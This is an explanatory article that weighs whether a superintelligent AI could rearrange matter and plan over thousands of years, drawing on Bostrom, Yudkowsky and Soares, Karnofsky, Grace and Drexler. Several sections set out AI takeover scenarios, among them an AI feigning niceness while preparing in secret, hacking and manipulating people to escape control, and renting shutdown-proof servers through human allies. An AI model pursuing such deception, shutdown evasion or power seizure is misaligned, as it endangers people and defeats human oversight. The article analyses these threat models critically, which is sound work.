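# Could a superintelligent AI rearrange matter at will and plan over thousands of years?

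## What the claim says

People who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often attribute two abilities to a sufficiently intelligent system. The first is control over matter, which would soon let the system make almost any object that the laws of nature allow. The second is planning over thousands of years, which would let it choose its present actions to bring about results that no one alive today will see. People who accept the claim tend to treat both abilities as consequences of intelligence. Critics answer that such feats also require things other than intelligence.

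Control of matter comes in degrees. At the lowest level, an AI runs equipment that people already own: it schedules a steel mill, steers a drone or sets the temperature in a chemical reactor. At the next level, it designs new machines and sends the drawings to factories with human staff. At a higher level, it runs a whole industrial chain without human workers, from the mine to the finished machine, and some of those machines make more machines. At the highest level, it puts single atoms in chosen places, which is the idea behind molecular nanotechnology. Someone can consistently accept the lowest level and reject the highest, but the phrase "rearranging matter at will" does not distinguish between these very different abilities.

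Planning over thousands of years also covers two things, choosing an action now for its effects thousands of years later and still pursuing the aim when that time has passed. Burying nuclear waste involves the first. A government looks for rock that should keep water out for many thousands of years, but nobody expects the same government to still be guarding the site at the end. A plan to settle distant stars requires both, because a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes a thousand years to cover a hundred light-years, and whatever is aboard must still carry out the original task on arrival.

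### Superintelligence and what it would act through

People use "superintelligence" loosely, but *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives a fairly exact definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo beats every human player at the board game Go, but it is not an ASI because it can only play Go. An ASI could be one mind in one place or millions of copies working in parallel.

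Human groups are an awkward benchmark because their tools keep improving. Given enough time, a group could even build an ASI and use it to solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated learning of 2010. Their ASI reliably outperforms such groups and works at least ten times faster. If the group has 30,000 experts, the ASI does more than 300,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less, roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field over a decade.

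The definition sets a high but finite standard. Nobody knows whether a research field with ten more years would cure ageing or build a self-copying factory, so meeting the definition does not settle whether a system could do either. Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", say that nobody can promise it could freely reshape matter with nanobots, and list physical and mathematical limits that would bind any intelligence. They also leave robotics, and how AI connects to the physical world more broadly, outside their scope. An argument that depends on ASI's ability to act on the physical world therefore has to add that ability as a separate assumption.

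An *actuator* is anything through which a system acts on the physical world, such as a robot, a laboratory instrument or a person it pays. Counting people as actuators matters a lot in the debate. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment from a distance, and earn money to acquire property and servers. Actuators of this kind already exist, but they are slower than software, and the human ones can refuse or call the police.

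Present-day actuators are a long way from the far end of the scale, so any route there has to pass through *bootstrapping*: using available tools to build better tools, and repeating this until the wanted technology exists. Machine tools developed in this way, with each generation of lathes cutting the parts for a more accurate one. Every round takes time, and a single missing tool can hold up all the rounds after it. (Writers on AI also use the word for a system that improves its own intelligence, which may need no new physical tools at all.)

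The last part of the claim concerns opposition, for which the debate borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nobody else had the power to stop it. A dictatorship or a democratic world republic could also be one, and a singleton may contain many different people and groups with their own goals. A world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

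Calling an AI system a singleton assumes that it has no effective rivals, so an argument that starts from a singleton leaves out how a system might overcome its rivals to become one. Bostrom's later threshold argument, which is about how capable a patient and unopposed agent would have to be to take over much of the reachable universe, starts from this assumption.

### Four questions about matter

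Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting and risk, makes a strong form of the claim. She expects that a year or two after superhuman AI systems take over invention, they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her and splits the argument into two parts. The first is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, which Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, finds quite plausible. The second is that enough excellent AI workers could then build the technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the particular technologies are to build.

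That neglected half itself contains four questions, which people often run together:

- Does physics permit the thing?
- Could anyone design it, in enough detail that it would work?
- Could anyone build it, starting from the tools that exist now?
- Could they build it quickly, and while others try to stop them?

A "yes" to one item on the list implies a "yes" to every item above it, but not to those below it. Epoch AI's historical cases show how wide the gaps between items can be. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and calculated that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described a system of three communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before such satellites existed. Both men were right about the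 physics and the outline of the design, but neither could have built the machine at the time. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and a full list of such proposals might look much worse. The delays also don't show how quickly the machines could have been built, since nobody spent all of those 41 years trying as hard as they could.

The four answers already differ for a commercial fusion power plant. Physics permits fusion, since it powers the Sun. On Earth, engineers measure success by Q, the ratio of the energy fusion releases to the energy that sustains it. Only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has achieved a Q above 1, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article for the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. But Q leaves out much of the energy a working plant consumes, and no experiment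 has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses, as nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026) points out.

Designs for fusion plants also exist. In June Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant. A dispute over tritium, a rare and unstable form of hydrogen used as fuel, shows why such designs may be incomplete. In Antena 3's *Miliarde de euro pentru fuziunea nucleară*, a Romanian account of a Euronews report, the German professor Sven Linow puts the world's stock at about 50 kilograms, half of which decays every 12.3 years. A plant would have to breed its own supply, and Linow says that no experiment has demonstrated this. Ulrich Sigel of Focused Energy, a fusion start-up, accepts that the problem is unsolved but calls it an engineering task, not a limit of physics. Both could be right, because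 physics may allow a process that no experiment has yet demonstrated.

Building has its own obstacles. Shankland reports that experts who reviewed early plans for SPARC, the demonstration machine planned to precede ARC, mainly doubted whether anyone could make its superconducting magnets. The first large prototype magnet worked in 2021. The company bootstrapped its supply chain in the ordinary industrial way. It had to find partners almost from scratch when construction of SPARC began, but by September it had more than 1,000 suppliers in over 30 countries, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). SPARC is nearly complete, and the company plans to switch it on in 2027.

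The company hopes to connect its first plant to the grid in the early 2030s. ITER, the large international fusion project in France, is a less encouraging precedent. The collaboration began in the 1980s and site construction in 2007, and current estimates put energy-producing reactions in 2039, according to WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation's first license* (2026). Fusion companies also face only mild resistance, from regulators and from environmental groups that would rather spend the money on wind and solar power. An AI system working against the wishes of governments would have to expect stronger resistance, possibly including the bombing of its building sites, or keep its work hidden.

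Intelligence helps with some of the four questions more than others. It cannot change what physics permits, though it may reveal that physics permits more than people thought. It helps most directly with design. Its effect on building depends on actuators, and its effect on speed depends on how much of the delay comes from slow thinking and how much from waiting for concrete, experiments and permits. Epoch AI therefore proposes naming a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating the time needed.

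One objection to such exercises is that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would think of. Epoch AI responds by modeling something weaker, such as a billion AI systems that each match top human experts. If those could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, more intelligent ones surely could. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still find a shorter way, but the exercise would at least identify the obstacles that way would have to avoid.

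### Three parts of planning

Long planning separates in a similar fashion, into predicting, keeping a goal and carrying out long work.

Predicting means judging, better than chance, how an act now will affect the world at the distant date. How hard that is depends on the subject. Astronomers can predict much about where the planets will be in the year 5000, but nobody can predict who will govern France then. A planner who can correct course along the way needs less prediction, but the other two parts then matter more, because someone with the same aim and the means to act on it must be there to make the corrections.

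Keeping a goal therefore requires more than survival. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, pause it for any length of time, restore it from a backup and move it to new hardware, so it need not end when a particular machine wears out. This makes it easy to preserve a record of a goal, but it does not ensure that the system would still act on that record after a thousand years of upgrades, successors and changed circumstances. It also does not remove the danger from rivals. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. That claim is about holding power and does not by itself show that the singleton's aims would stay the same.

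Carrying out long work means completing a very large number of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones, while noticing and repairing the errors that build up. An agent could forecast well and never change its goal, yet still fail because things broke faster than it could repair them. A system could also run a mine for a century without help, without being able to predict what the world would look like at the end.

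Some versions of the claim assume an agent that already has much of the temperament that long planning requires. Bostrom's threshold concerns a "wise" singleton, meaning one that is patient and savvy about existential risks, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his book *Superintelligence*. The same summary lists "strategizing", the skill of achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, among the abilities that would matter most to an AI system seeking control of the world.

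### Which dangers depend on these abilities

Many people encounter these two abilities in stories about human extinction and reject the whole story because of them. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which takes AI risk seriously, cites the "sci-fi" elements in such scenarios as a common reason others don't. So it matters which threat models (accounts of how the harm would happen) need these elements.

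The threshold argument depends on both great control over matter and very long-term planning. Remaking much of the reachable universe requires industry that can reproduce itself far from Earth and an aim that outlasts journeys of thousands of years or more. Scenarios in which a superintelligence suddenly overpowers humanity with a new technology need less. They require it to gain control of matter quickly and without detection, but the plan may run for only months or years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends a scenario of this kind. The objections it addresses, as listed in its online *Resources for Chapter 6*, follow the distinctions drawn above: that an AI system is stuck inside a computer, that it cannot break the laws of physics, and that a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop.

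Karnofsky's essay in Cold Takes argues that AI systems no more capable than skilled people could be dangerous if they were extremely numerous, even if they could not rearrange matter at will or plan over thousands of years. Using estimates from an earlier forecasting report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply. If they coordinated against humanity, they could use hacking, human allies, ordinary robots and kinds of weapons that people already understand.

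Karnofsky grants that people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he argues that the systems could obtain property safe from shutdown, for instance by having human allies rent it for them. His argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on molecular machines or thousand-year plans. Unlike a superintelligence that could build anything, these AI systems would need people to run the power stations and chip factories until robots could do it.

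## The threshold argument, premise by premise

Nick Bostrom set out the threshold argument in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of that chapter is about how an AI system might seize control of the world, but the threshold concerns an agent that already has control. Bostrom concluded that such an agent would not need to be very capable to spread through space and use most of what it reached, as long as it could take its time.

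He called the dividing line the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. *Superintelligence 8* says a set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" here means patient and aware of existential risks, the dangers that could destroy a civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. The same summary puts the potential gain at 10⁸⁵ computational operations or more, equivalent to about 10⁵⁸ human lives run as software. That is about 10²⁷ operations per life.

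The chapter also lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for weapons, surveillance and space transport
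- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom calls these abilities *superpowers*, but only when the system's skill substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. An AI system that wrote better malware than any human hacker would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams could together match it. This is a much higher bar than the threshold. An agent without opponents doesn't need to surpass anyone, so it could exceed the threshold without having any superpowers.

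Bostrom thinks humanity already exceeds the threshold. A united and patient humanity with today's science could postpone the dangerous technologies, improve its education and decision-making, and check each step before taking the next. He also thinks some quite lopsided sets of skills would be enough, since a system can use one strong skill to gain others. An AI system good at AI research, for instance, could give itself the social skills it lacked.

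Anyone who wants to use the threshold to draw conclusions about a superintelligence needs five premises:

1. The threshold is low.
2. A superintelligence would exceed it.
3. The superintelligence would have an actuator to start from.
4. It would be unopposed.
5. It would be patient, and careful about existential risks.

If all five hold, the system could reshape much of the reachable universe. Whether it would want to is a further question.

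### Low in ability, unlimited in time

Nobody has observed a civilisation settling other stars, so the case for a low threshold rests on reasoning. It assumes that physics permits interstellar probes and industry at their destination, that the agent keeps learning until it acquires the technologies it lacks at the start, and that it survives long enough to do so. Karnofsky's essay in Cold Takes offers some support for the survival premise by noting that civilisation has lasted for thousands of years, which suggests that natural disasters large enough to end it are rare. The main danger is then the agent's own mistakes, which is why Bostrom requires it to be wise.

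The threshold is low mainly because the argument assumes a patient agent. An agent that needs five years to develop its spacecraft exceeds the threshold, but so does one that needs 50,000. "Low" therefore describes the ability required at the start, not how soon the agent would finish. So a low threshold doesn't support Cotra's expectation of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of AI taking over invention.

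The claim also creates a problem for people who use it as a warning. According to the claim, humanity already exceeds the threshold, but eight billion people have not taken over a single neighbouring planet. Bostrom attributes this to a lack of coordination and patience, not ability. Proving that a future AI system would exceed the threshold therefore does not by itself prove that it would gain control.

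### Intelligence and the means to use it

Whether a superintelligence would exceed every threshold that ordinary humanity exceeds depends on what the word "capabilities" covers. Besides intellect, humanity's capabilities include hands, farms, mines and power stations, and the people who know how to run them. A superintelligence on a rack of servers may start with none of these.

Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of the confusion to the word "intelligence". Some writers define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, while others mean cognitive ability, which IQ tests measure. Under the first definition, a more intelligent system is necessarily more powerful, but then it is doubtful that AI researchers are working on intelligence, because they work on cognitive abilities, while people throughout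 the economy work on the wider ability to achieve goals.

Vinding asks readers to suppose that everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. People could then improve their machines more quickly, but he says most machines and energy technology already operate at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double a couple of times at most. Building more machines would also take energy and existing machines.

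This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would transform industry in a month. It is weaker against the threshold argument, because an unopposed agent can spend centuries building more power stations as well as better ones.

The agent still needs something to begin with. Bostrom thinks that in a world that already has human industry, a screen on which a human accomplice could read the system's messages would be enough to start bootstrapping. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their book, that an AI system could take control of existing industrial machines instead of inventing its own. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories, and today's DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

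What an AI could achieve with a screen and an accomplice depends partly on what other people allow. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president. People may give AI systems few of these advantages, and any money an AI system earns would normally go to its owner. Some know-how is also missing from the internet. For example, a factory reflects many decisions by the people who built it, and even its owner may not be able to write them all down.

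AI systems already send messages and write programs that people run, so the premise about actuators is easy to grant in its weakest form. Getting from there to an industry that the system controls is harder. The threshold argument allows unlimited time for this step, but people who argue that AI is an urgent danger can't assume that much time.

### Opponents and patience

Because Bostrom's definition leaves out opponents, the threshold provides no evidence that resistance would fail. Summaries of the book can easily lose this point. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, draws from chapter 6 the premise that a superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control, including people. Bostrom does argue for something similar, but he bases it on the superpowers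 and a takeover scenario rather than the threshold. In the scenario, an AI system improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people.

The preceding chapter discusses how a project might become a singleton, and uses the American nuclear monopoly as a rough analogy. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it may have been able to impose a world government. Some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell, recommended threatening or carrying out a first strike. In 1946 the US government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

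Bostrom thinks several things that restrain human organisations would restrain an AI system less. Members of a human conspiracy have to worry that a smaller group of insiders will push them out, but a unified agent has no insiders. People also gain less and less from each additional resource, so few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, whereas an AI system might value the last star as much as the first. These are reasonable conjectures about an agent that already has an overwhelming advantage. But in the one historical case he examines closely, a huge advantage did not produce a singleton.

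Having an actuator is also in tension with having no opponents, because the most useful actuators today are people and the factories they run. An AI that killed its opponents would also kill the people who run its power stations, and it would need robots that could already replace them. If it left people alive, it would have to keep billions of potential opponents obedient, or at least ignorant of what it was doing.

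Bostrom's definition also assumes the other condition, patience. Grace argues that a goal gives an agent a reason to transform the universe only if it places enough value on the distant future. Someone who mostly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend it gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often have goals that are years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little commercial reason to train AI systems with much longer aims. Grace allows that training could produce such aims unintentionally.

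Grace also doubts that conquest is worthwhile for many goals. For example, controlling the universe would probably help a little with her own goal of having a good romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. Conquest would presumably be easier for a superintelligence than for her, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the best means to most goals.

Bostrom's two descriptions of the agent are in some tension. He expects that an AI system might take gambles for control of the world that a human government would refuse, but he describes the wise singleton as exceptionally careful. One goal could produce both kinds of behaviour, since an agent that values every star equally has a reason to gamble while it has almost nothing and a reason to be cautious once it has a lot to lose. But it takes a separate argument to show that the agent would have such a goal, and another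 to show that it would keep that goal for thousands of years.

### Two versions that allow for opponents

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the system still faces opposition and defeats it with superior technology. It relies on human infrastructure until it has developed "a more advanced means of rearranging matter", and after that it no longer needs people or has to fear them.

They address the objection that taking over the world requires a whole civilisation. Raising and training a person takes decades, but anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system almost at once. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release, and compare that number to the population of a small nation. They put little weight on the comparison, because they expect a superintelligence to be far more capable than any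 person and do not think one instance corresponds to one human.

Waiting does little for such a system, because every extra year gives its opponents more time to notice what it is doing, restrict its access to laboratories or build AI systems of their own. This version therefore depends heavily on speed, and the one-shot claim would greatly strengthen it. A superintelligence that could design a working new technology from existing data would need few experiments and few suppliers. Otherwise, each failed prototype would delay it and give someone another chance to discover the project.

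Yudkowsky and Soares support their view with human history. A few humans who "started out naked on the savannah" bootstrapped their way to a technological civilisation, and they weren't that smart. This is decent evidence that bootstrapping can go a very long way, but it took many thousands of years, which is evidence against it being fast. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would begin with modern industry, which would save most of that time. But it would also begin among the people who own that industry and could oppose it, whereas our ancestors had no such opponents.

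Karnofsky's version relies on the number of AI copies instead of exotic technology. The several hundred million copies in his example would have only human-level abilities, but they would outnumber the employees of Google or Intel by more than 1,000 to one and the personnel of the American armed forces by more than 100 to one. He assumes that the system can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, that training it takes far more computing power than running it, and that one developer would use all its training hardware to run copies.

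An obvious objection is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky regards this as a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about technology. He thinks it fails if the AI systems have goals different from ours and are willing to work together against us, because the outcome would then depend on each side's total resources. He assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building systems that coordinate in this way, so his essay covers who would win such a conflict but not how likely it is. Copies of one model might coordinate easily. Models from rival companies would first have to discover that they had a common interest, and asking about it could be dangerous for them.

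Karnofsky doesn't expect warning signs to settle the matter either. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which a population may avoid hopeless attacks for years and then start fighting quickly once it sees a real chance of winning. He also imagines the AI systems acquiring a headquarters where they could safely run servers and factories. With enough weapons and human allies there, they could make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries do today.

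Grace replies that both the amount of AI labour and its purpose matter. AI systems with slightly more combined ability than the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Between these extremes, most AI labour might go into tasks the owners assigned, leaving only a small part for scheming. If the total grew over decades, people would also gain decades of experience in dealing with attempts to grab power. Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on hundreds of millions of copies appearing all at once, when the developer finishes training.

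### Did intelligence make humans dominant?

Bostrom begins chapter 6 with the best-known evidence that greater intelligence brings greater power, which is humans' position relative to other animals. He argues that human brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than other animals' brains, and that this lets people pass on culture more efficiently, so that knowledge and technology accumulate. If a small difference had such results, a being much more intelligent than humans could be extremely powerful.

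Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015). He objects that this reasoning covers only the last step. Brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, and those gains brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent computer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks whether the comparison might be more like an elephant and a mouse. The elephant is much more intelligent, but it does not rule over mice. Grace makes the same point with elephants and gnats.

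The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a response titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It objects that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, including that intelligence could be infinite and could bring "virtual omnipotence". The correction is fair, but Davis's point about brains still holds. It requires only that Bostrom claim that a large gain in intelligence tends to bring a large gain in power, and the history of animal brains is poor evidence for that claim.

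A better answer to Davis is that brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and power need not rise smoothly with either. Perhaps extra intelligence gives an animal little power until the animal can build on what earlier generations learned, and a great deal after that. We would then expect the long flat stretch and the sudden rise. But on this account humans crossed a single threshold, which doesn't show whether there is another above it.

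It is also unclear what changed. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that the key change may have been the ability to store and communicate information, not general intelligence. Another argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet in what they could do, although intelligence has changed too little since then to explain the difference. Someone replied that Stone Age people had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both observations fit the cultural explanation, since people learn from one another how to make clothing, fire and stone tools.

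Grace develops the cultural explanation by comparing two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average twenty-first-century American, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's accumulated work and from better ways of coordinating with them. Being twice as clever as everyone else would get him a larger share of what everybody can buy, but not technology twice as good. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years.

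That is a strong argument against expecting a single system slightly cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. It is much weaker against a superintelligence as defined by Genewein and colleagues, which they compare with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Grace also concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating. If those were the real sources of human power, AI systems might be in a better position than an explanation based on individual brilliance suggests. The cultural explanation therefore fits Karnofsky's army of copies rather well.

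Grace also compares living people. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She uses chess to answer the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Rough figures put the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, and the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves at 400 to 2,800. So the range of human ability can be wide compared with the range below it. But the earnings figures come from a society with courts and police, where clever people can rarely just take what they want, so they are better evidence of what intelligence achieves against opposition than of what it can achieve without any.

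The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. If he is right, the human step was the last of its kind. He compares people to computers. A computer of fairly modest design can run any program, given enough time and memory, and more elaborate computers can only do the same things faster or with more memory. He also argues that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge.

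Together these claims set a low threshold, which humanity already meets, because beings who can acquire any knowledge could eventually do whatever physics permits. But the same claims also rule out a difference in kind between people and a superintelligence. A superintelligence could never be to people what people are to mice, because a mouse cannot understand physics at all, while a person could in principle follow anything a superintelligence worked out. An AI system might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to increase their own speed and memory.

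Unlike the theorem about computers, Deutsch's claim about human minds is a philosophical argument, and it may be wrong. Even if it is right, it offers less protection than it appears to. A difference in speed hardly matters for a singleton with unlimited time, but it could decide a conflict, because being able to understand a weapon in principle doesn't help defenders who would need a century to do it.

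### Diminishing returns

Another argument is that intelligence brings power, but each further increase brings less. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) says that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But most decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other things whose future is uncertain, and more reasoning doesn't help once all the reliable information has been used. For example, crime statistics may show where burglaries are common, but no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has data on the passing feelings and circumstances that lead to it.

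Heylighen adds that an AI system cannot make up for missing data by improving itself. Redesigning its own software may help it think faster or correct mistakes, but to learn more about the world it has to observe the world and test its ideas there. He thinks people working with AI, robots and scientific instruments will do this better than any independent AI system could.

He combines this with an argument about the number of possibilities. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to examine 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, to cover them all. The real world has even more possibilities. To eliminate every obstacle to its plans, an AI system would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and every living person, as well as the interactions between its remedies. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but creates a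 risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could eliminate all possible obstacles.

That conclusion is surely right, but chess also shows why it proves less than he wants. No program examines 10⁸⁸ sequences, yet the best ones beat every human player, because winning requires only better moves than the opponent's, not perfect ones. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by going straight to plausible next steps. He believes they learn human values along with what is plausible, which would make them safer. If so, the reassurance comes from their values, and the number of possibilities does little to limit what they can do.

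The argument from missing information is harder to answer. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Tetlock had earlier found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The project's best forecasters, known as superforecasters, mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the project's other forecasters were about events 100 days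 away.

So people without superhuman abilities made progress in a field that had looked hopeless. However, most of the questions concerned events within a year or so. The results are some evidence that a superintelligence would be a better strategist over months, which is the period that matters for a sudden takeover, but little evidence about how well it would plan over centuries.

How far an AI could surpass human performance also differs between tasks. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, distinguishes tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. A commenter on their post objected that an AI with such limits could still be enormously superior to humans. The commenter's example was an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious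 people, each running at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. It could not predict next month's weather, but nobody would want to compete with it. Its superiority comes from numbers, speed and robots, so it would remain even if greater individual intelligence brought no further benefit.

Diminishing returns therefore weaken the three versions to very different degrees. Bostrom's version can tolerate them because his singleton does not need to outthink anybody, and Karnofsky's can because his copies were never supposed to be more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky and Soares's version is the most vulnerable, because their superintelligence must turn better thinking into technology that its opponents cannot match or stop. But they have one good reply. Grace observes that the value of skill in a contest depends on whether you are better than your opponent, so an improvement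 that would hardly matter to someone working alone can still decide who wins.

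## Design studies of molecular machines and self-copying probes

The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe wins by using technology that nobody has built. Most of the evidence that such technology could exist comes from *exploratory engineering*, which uses known physics to determine whether a machine nobody can build yet would work. The engineer picks a design, calculates its forces, heat and errors, and leaves wide margins where the physics is uncertain.

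A design study can show that physics permits a machine by giving one sound design, even if nobody would ever choose to build it. The study doesn't show that we could get from today's tools to the machine, or how long that would take. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) applied this method to travel between galaxies. They acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine fits known physics than to estimate "when, how and if" anyone could build it. A failed design shows even less, because it rules out only that design.

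### Drexler's molecular factory

The best-known design study of molecular machines is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which became the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler studied *atomically precise manufacturing*, which means building useful objects in quantity with every atom in its designed place.

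Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. In Drexler's factory, conveyors carry reactive molecules to tiny arms, which press them against the workpiece at a chosen spot to form or break a specific bond. He calls this *mechanosynthesis*. Larger machines then join the small parts into bigger ones until the product is big enough to pick up.

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) lists the book's main figures. The arms position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a typical chemical bond, and each performs more than a million operations a second. A factory makes a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and can double the stock of production equipment in the same time.

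These speeds follow from size. A part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, so a kilogram of small machines can do far more work than a kilogram of large ones. The arm in *Nanosystems* contains about four million atoms, according to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024). If each operation added one atom, the arm would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. But one arm would be far too slow to make anything large. Chris Phoenix calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram. Making a kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once, so the devices would have to build most of the other devices.

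Heat is the obvious difficulty. Everything at this scale shakes at room temperature, and an arm that shakes too much will attach a molecule in the wrong place. The arm behaves roughly like a spring, for which the average squared displacement is

σ² = kT / s

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose that a stray of 0.1 nanometres causes an error. That is five standard deviations, which happens about once in two million tries. Making the arm four times as stiff halves the shaking, and the same error becomes rarer than one in 10²². A full calculation also has to include the forces between the molecules, but this is why Drexler's arms are thick and stubby, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

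Drexler's simplest design for a self-copying machine has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle report that this design could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, while Drexler expected one in 10¹⁵ from mature systems. At one error in 10⁸ operations, and with one operation per atom, about four in five copies would have no errors. But a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even one error in 10¹⁵ would leave about 50 billion errors. A working factory would therefore need spare parts and ways to reject bad ones, and *Nanosystems* has sections on redundancy and reliability.

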